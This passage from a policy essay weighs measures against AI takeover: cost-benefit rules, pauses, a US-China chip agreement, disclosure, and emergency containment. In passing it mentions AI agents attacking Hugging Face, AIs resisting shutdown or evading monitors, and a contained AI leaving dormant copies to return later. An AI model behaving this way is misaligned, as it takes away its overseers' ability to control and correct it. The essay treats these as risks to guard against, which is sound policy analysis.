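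The Hugging Face attack is also evidence against this version, because a system that had already secured its position would have had good reason to stop the agents from exposing themselves.

In a more plausible version, which doesn't require a hidden AI, people might still be able to switch everything off, but competition and money could keep them from ever agreeing to do it for long enough. This is close to the second route in Kokotajlo's post, and the evidence against it is weaker. The pauses so far were voluntary and lasted days or weeks. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the news of its delay spread, Tech Trenches reports. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, but they evidently didn't treat six weeks as a serious loss.

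Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. His main reason is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a verified agreement with China would weaken that reason considerably. If a pause is infeasible, it is already too late for one important measure, or that measure was never possible.

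This claim is also easier to refute than the one about a hidden AI. No government has yet tried to make a leading company stop a training run that the company wanted to continue, but if one succeeded and the company's rivals did not carry on in its place, the claim would be false.

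## What a decision-maker can do without knowing the date

A government or company that wants to prevent an AI takeover has to choose between acting now and waiting for better evidence. If it waits, it can avoid measures that turn out to be unnecessary, but the measures it does need may no longer work by the time the evidence arrives.

### When a measure is worth its cost

On the simplest rule, a measure is worth taking if

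reduction in risk × loss avoided > cost

Suppose someone values the loss from a takeover at $1,000 trillion, or about eight years of the world's economic output. A measure that costs $100 billion would then break even if it lowered the chance of takeover by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000.

People with very different estimates of the risk can therefore support many of the same measures. The alarmed forecaster and the sceptic from the section on the argument for takeover put the risk by 2029 at 15% and 1.2%. If both think a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, the forecaster should be willing to pay up to $15 trillion for it and the sceptic up to $1.2 trillion. They disagree only about measures that cost between those amounts. A long halt to AI development might cost that much, but better security at AI companies or a few hundred government inspectors would cost far less than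 $1.2 trillion.

This helps explain why Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed, in their debate on Patel's podcast, that the world needs a plan even if Erdil's probabilities are right. If they differed only in their odds of AI better than any human expert before 2029 (over 50% for Kokotajlo, about 20% for Erdil), any measure with an expected benefit of more than two and a half times its cost at 50% would still be worth taking at 20%. But they also disagree about how well such AI would treat humans, so they could still disagree about how much to spend on a plan.

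Sarma and colleagues point out in their RAND review that the rule makes almost any precaution look worthwhile if the possible loss is large enough. One way to limit this problem is to count the chance that a measure makes things worse. Suppose a measure has a 10% chance of lowering the risk by two percentage points and a 15% chance of raising it by two, perhaps by letting a less careful company take the lead. On average, it raises the risk by 0.1 points, so the measure looks worse as the possible loss grows.

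### What six months of waiting could cost

In this example, every number is invented except the 15%, which is Christiano's September estimate for a catastrophic loss of control within three years. A decision-maker thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 15% or 1%. A measure would remove a fifth of the risk, which is 3 points if the risk is high and 0.2 points if it is low. The decision-maker considers the cost as bad as one point of risk. Acting now then has an average net benefit of

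0.5 × (3 − 1) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.6 points

Waiting six months could reveal which figure is right and avoid an unnecessary intervention if the risk is low. But if the risk is high, the last date to start an effective intervention might pass during the wait. If the chance of that is a constant 30% a year, it is about 16% over six months.

| Choice | Chance that the evidence points the right way | Chance of missing the last useful start date | Net benefit in points |
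|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | — | — | 0.60 |
| Wait, with perfect evidence | 100% | 16% | 0.84 |
| Wait, with fairly good evidence | 80% | 16% | 0.59 |
| Wait, with better evidence | 90% | 16% | 0.72 |
| Prepare now, decide in six months | 80% | 4% | 0.69, minus the cost of preparing |

With perfect evidence, waiting is better unless the chance of missing the date is above 40%. If the evidence is right only 80% of the time, waiting is worse once that chance is above 15%. (The calculation assumes the decision-maker would know that the date had passed. Someone who didn't know might pay for a measure that could no longer work, so waiting would be worth less.)

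Six months probably wouldn't produce evidence that good. By June 2027 people would know whether a superhuman AI researcher had arrived in February, the earliest date the AI Futures Project's methods gave, but they still couldn't rule out the group's dates in late 2027. Anthropic has promised an analysis of how fast it is progressing, but outsiders may not be able to check that analysis.

Preparing first does better than acting now or waiting unprepared, as long as the preparation itself subtracts less than about 0.09 points. Here it reduces the chance of missing the date from 16% to 4%, because a government with a draft law and trained inspectors can start the measure later and still finish in time. Better evidence also makes waiting more valuable, which is a reason to make companies disclose data before anyone has decided what to do with it.

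### Planning for 2027 and for later

Some people would concentrate on the early dates because little time remains to prepare for them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the critical events happen by the end of 2028 and a 70% chance that they happen later. Suppose also that a project would lower the risk by one percentage point in the early case, when few other people have time to help, and by 0.2 points in the late case, when others would probably do much of the same work. The early case then contributes 0.3 points to the average benefit and the late case only 0.14, even though the late case is more than twice as likely.

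But that works only for quick projects. If this one took three years, it would contribute nothing in the early case, so an early date would be no reason to choose it.

Sarma and colleagues instead favour investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a completely different technology. Governments could build technical expertise, learn to evaluate AI systems, track what they can do and maintain forums for international coordination. Other measures make sense only if AI arrives early, such as strict safety requirements in the near term, or only if it arrives late, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs. Sarma and colleagues want governments that choose such measures to be open about the timeline they are assuming.

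They admit that many of their preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. This is a serious problem if most of the danger comes from AI takeover happening that early.

TheZvi sets a stricter test. A plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 might allow, or if it assumes that 2027 is decisive and has no fallback if things take longer. A five-year programme to train safety researchers fails the first half of the test. A campaign that uses all its money and political support on a single pause next spring fails the second. Together they could pass if the campaign kept something in reserve, so the test is more useful for judging a whole set of measures than for judging each one separately.

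TheZvi also says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. If he is right, measures meant for the earliest forecast dates mostly have to delay superintelligence.

Different measures also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can be shown to do before release, and would assume the shorter plausible timelines. Economic measures could wait for observed effects on wages and jobs, but governments would have to build retraining programmes and unemployment insurance years ahead. Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecast.

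They suggest reconsidering plans that assume slow AI progress if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second condition might be met soon, since by Anthropic's own rating, AI was already doing most of the task in 26% of the company's research work in August.

Sarma and colleagues don't want these conditions to trigger a fixed response, because people struggle to set thresholds in advance and argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. That flexibility is reasonable for a government facing an unfamiliar problem, but a company under competitive pressure could keep discussing a threshold and never act on it. One compromise is to make a review automatic when a condition is met, with a deadline and a requirement to publish the reasons for any decision to carry on.

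### What people have proposed

Proposals for the next few years range from disclosing data to placing the world's AI chips under joint control. In one of the most recent, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis calls for the United States to set up a standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. If the body found major risks, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown. The lead times in the table are rough estimates, based partly on the record in the previous section.

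| Proposal | Mechanism | Lead time | Reversibility | Chief objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: industry-wide pause, then an international agreement | Companies stop together, then the US and China jointly control AI chips | Days or weeks for a pause, at least one to two years for a verified agreement | A pause is easy to end, and an agreement can collapse | The US and China would have to settle who keeps which advantages |
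| Christiano: pause until security and alignment are ready | Companies stop improving frontier algorithms | Days or weeks | Easy to end | Outsiders can't easily tell whether research has stopped |
| Amodei: three steps | Outside evaluators, common standards, then coordination between governments | Weeks for access, months or years for the rest | Easy to end until it becomes law | Companies control the first step |
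| Hassabis: standards body | Testing before launch, and a coordinated slowdown if necessary | Probably a year or more if it needs a law | A later law could end it | Companies use models internally before launch |
| Compulsory disclosure | Congress obtains evidence such as METR's unredacted report | Weeks or months | Nobody can take back a leaked secret | It could help rivals go faster |
| Emergency preparation | Plans and equipment for containing an AI that is out of control | Months for automatic cut-offs, years for infrastructure | Plans are easy to change, but a shutdown could do lasting damage | It fails if nobody notices the AI |

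### A pause followed by an agreement with China

Lifland and colleagues called in November for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement that their group had already described in detail. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade instead of a single year.

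Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the agreement is supposed to work without trust. Very few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments could ensure that every new chip goes to a licensed customer. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and move them to sites that both countries can inspect. Companies would keep training models there, below a capability limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would hold AI at about the level of the best human experts and use it, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

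The forecasters think the two governments could find 98.5% of the chips. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 15% and the American share at 75%. If each country hid 1.5% of its chips, China would have about 0.2% of the world's capacity outside the agreement and the United States about 1.1%. The forecasters estimate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with its hidden chips. But a Chinese negotiator could object that the same error rate would leave the United States with about five times as much hidden capacity as China.

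The equipment for checking what a data centre is doing would take one to two years to get ready. If work started this month, it would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the pause has to come first, and it would have to last much longer than Anthropic's six weeks.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats a shared interest as a workable bargain. Both governments may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites with military links. He argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

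That is the strongest objection to the agreement. Astral Codex Ten suggests China might accept because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie, but this is also a reason for Americans to refuse. In November 2024 the two governments agreed not to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, which shows they can agree on a narrow danger, but that agreement required neither to admit inspectors or give up a lead.

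The plan's supporters also worry about going too slowly, because international agreements can break down. The New START treaty and its predecessor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous model, and inspectors couldn't find every such laboratory. Astral Codex Ten therefore argues that the agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

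A badly managed slowdown could even increase the danger. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that it could use up political support and a country's lead over its rivals while unused computing power accumulates. Computing power for running AI was growing about 2.5 times a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that rate, companies would have 6.25 times as much after a two-year pause. By the formula in the section on company studies, with equal weight on researchers and computing power, research would restart at 2.5 times its old pace. A pause therefore needs a rule about new chips or a gradual restart. According to the Plan A post, a crude slowdown is still probably better than none, but the difference between a crude slowdown and a well-managed one is bigger.

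### Slowing down before it becomes urgent

Christiano wants to slow down now so that companies can stop later, when stopping matters most. TheZvi quotes him telling Patel that the risk of losing control over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In September his figure was 4%. He would pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are good enough to continue.

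His argument depends heavily on the risk of theft. If a foreign government steals a dangerous model while the company is pausing to study it, the company is in a close race with someone who may be less careful, and it has to end the pause. Better security before the model exists would prevent this, and would also help people who want to beat China instead of slowing down.

A pause on algorithms would be hard to check. A large training run needs a data centre full of chips, but researchers can develop a new training method with small experiments that outsiders would struggle to distinguish from ordinary product work. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference more easily, so Christiano's pause would work better alongside Amodei's first step.

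Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* summarises a plan Amodei proposed in September. First, outside evaluators would get continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether a company met its safety standards and report incidents. Second, companies would agree on common standards with government help. Third, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones.

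Giving evaluators access is useful only if somebody can act on what they find. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She also cites a clause, added to OpenAI's safety framework in 2025, under which the company might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Common standards would prevent that only if they were binding even on companies that would rather not join.

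To cover models that companies use in their own research, Hassabis's 30-day period should start before a company lets a model work on its successor.

### Making companies disclose what they know

Disclosure is the least demanding of these proposals. Congress could call for METR's unredacted report and question companies under oath. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests asking which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether any safety test went so badly that they didn't publish it.

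In the waiting example, raising the reliability of the evidence from 80% to 90% added 0.13 points, about a fifth of the value of the measure. The gain would be zero if officials acted the same way whatever the evidence showed.

Anthropic's concern that disclosure would help others go faster is a good reason to hold a closed session with technical staff present and to ask about growth rates before training methods, but not a good reason to withhold the evidence from everyone with the power to act on it.

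### Preparing for an AI that is already out of control

Emergency preparation would still be useful even if every attempt to slow AI development failed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidents, in which AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, from attacks by an AI that resists control. For accidents, it recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. Companies and regulators could install these now without much political opposition.

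If an AI adapted to each response, governments would have to escalate their measures. They could start by monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems, then cut off networks and computing power, and finally shut down electricity or factories. They would need legal authority in advance, because officials can't work out during an attack who is allowed to turn off a country's power.

A contained AI might still have dormant copies on other devices and return when people restore the network, so responders would have to remove the threat before relaxing containment measures. Shutting off power could disrupt food supplies and kill people who depend on medical equipment. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine would reduce that harm, which would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown.

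These preparations do better on TheZvi's test than most. Automatic cut-offs could help in 2027, and backup power would be useful in 2040 or after an ordinary storm. But *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* leaves out detection, and OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. An emergency plan can't help until someone knows there is an emergency, and it offers little against a gradual handover of control.

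### The case against slowing down

Many opponents of a pause fear that China would overtake the United States. With five times as much computing power as China, American companies could probably pause briefly without losing their lead, but a long pause without China would be risky. BetaKit reports that Christiano himself says there are risks in not using AI when other countries do. The objection is strongest against a pause by one company or country and much weaker against disclosure or better security.

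Delaying AI also delays its benefits. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of a takeover that kills everyone by at least 0.7 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay would lose. If a takeover would kill one person in ten, the pause would have to lower the risk by about seven points. The more deaths people expect AI to prevent, the larger the reduction in risk they should require from a pause. This calculation leaves out future generations and human self-determination.

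Most forecasts of AI's benefits are less extreme. If a year's delay meant losing treatments that would prevent a fifth of the world's ten million annual cancer deaths, the figure would be about 0.02 points instead of 0.7. Rodriguez notes that a halt to frontier development would leave today's models in use, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to use them. The plan in *AI 2040* allows for even greater benefits. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, though this growth is part of the scenario and not evidence that a slowdown would be painless.

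A long delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Astral Codex Ten treats this as another reason to limit the delay to decades.

Restrictions can also concentrate power. Sarma and colleagues warn that compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and that limits on open models could leave a few laboratories in control. Under the *AI 2040* plan, two governments would decide how capable anyone's AI could be. But racing ahead could give even more power to whoever controls the first superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. That protects against a single ruler but gives thieves more targets, so it conflicts with the tight security Christiano wants.

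Another objection is that a false alarm would damage credibility. Even if Christiano's 15% was exactly right, there was an 85% chance of no catastrophe within three years, and many people would then say he had been wrong. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that. A failed prediction would strengthen suspicion of their motives. If people agreed to a costly pause because they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and none appeared, they might refuse a second pause in 2030.

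Forecasters would do better to state a probability, and say in advance what would lower it, than to say nothing until the evidence is certain. Waiting would protect their reputations but leave everyone else no time to act. A campaign that tells people 2027 is their last chance risks much more of its credibility than one that argues for precautions against a possible takeover.

### What to start now

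An AI bill would have more support in Congress than before but would still face a veto from President Trump. Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. If they all voted for the bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

Legislators can start with measures that many in both parties already support, such as protecting model weights from theft and enforcing limits on chip exports. They could fund the government's AI testing agency through a bill that the president can't easily veto, like the annual defence bill. The Senate can question nominees for jobs that affect AI, and either chamber can begin hearings without the president's consent.

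Wiblin thinks the willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater after another shocking incident, and he wants people to draft good laws before then. He expects that the public will be angry and that the legislators involved will know less about AI than those who work on it today. That is a good reason to draft laws early and to include an expiry date, since a law passed in anger could punish companies without making anyone safer.

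A company's board could decide now who has the authority to stop a training run, and choose someone whose bonus doesn't depend on finishing it. It could hold shutdown drills and pay for security before the next model requires it. It could also promise to pause if its main rivals do. Such a promise wouldn't hold the company back unless the others joined, and it would have the opposite effect to OpenAI's clause, because one company's caution would encourage the others to be cautious too.

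Funders can pay for work that companies have little reason to do, such as developing the inspection equipment an international agreement would need. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten post, has recommended grants for this. Funders can also support independent measurements of how much AI speeds up research, which would help every other decision-maker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also proposes AI tools for forecasting and negotiation. It singles out agreements to share power as possible only before an intelligence explosion, since whoever was ahead afterwards would have little reason to sign.

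A funder should also ask when each project will produce something useful. Some grants should yield results within six months and others over several years, so that neither an early nor a late takeover makes all of them worthless.

Each decision-maker should write down what would change their plans before the results arrive. The conditions in the table are suggestions.

| Decision-maker | Speed up if | Stand down if |
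|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Unredacted data confirm that AI alone makes progress at least 1.7 times as fast, or an AI resists being shut down | Checked data from several companies show little acceleration through 2027, in which case temporary limits can expire |
| Company board | AI supplies most of the main ideas for a new model, or evades monitors during real work | Outside testers repeatedly plant sabotage and the monitors catch nearly all of it, in which case the board can ease restrictions |
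| Funder | AI begins to design evaluations that METR's researchers consider useful, in which case money should move to projects that finish within months | AI's 80% time horizon on real research tasks stays under an hour through 2027, in which case more money can go to longer projects |
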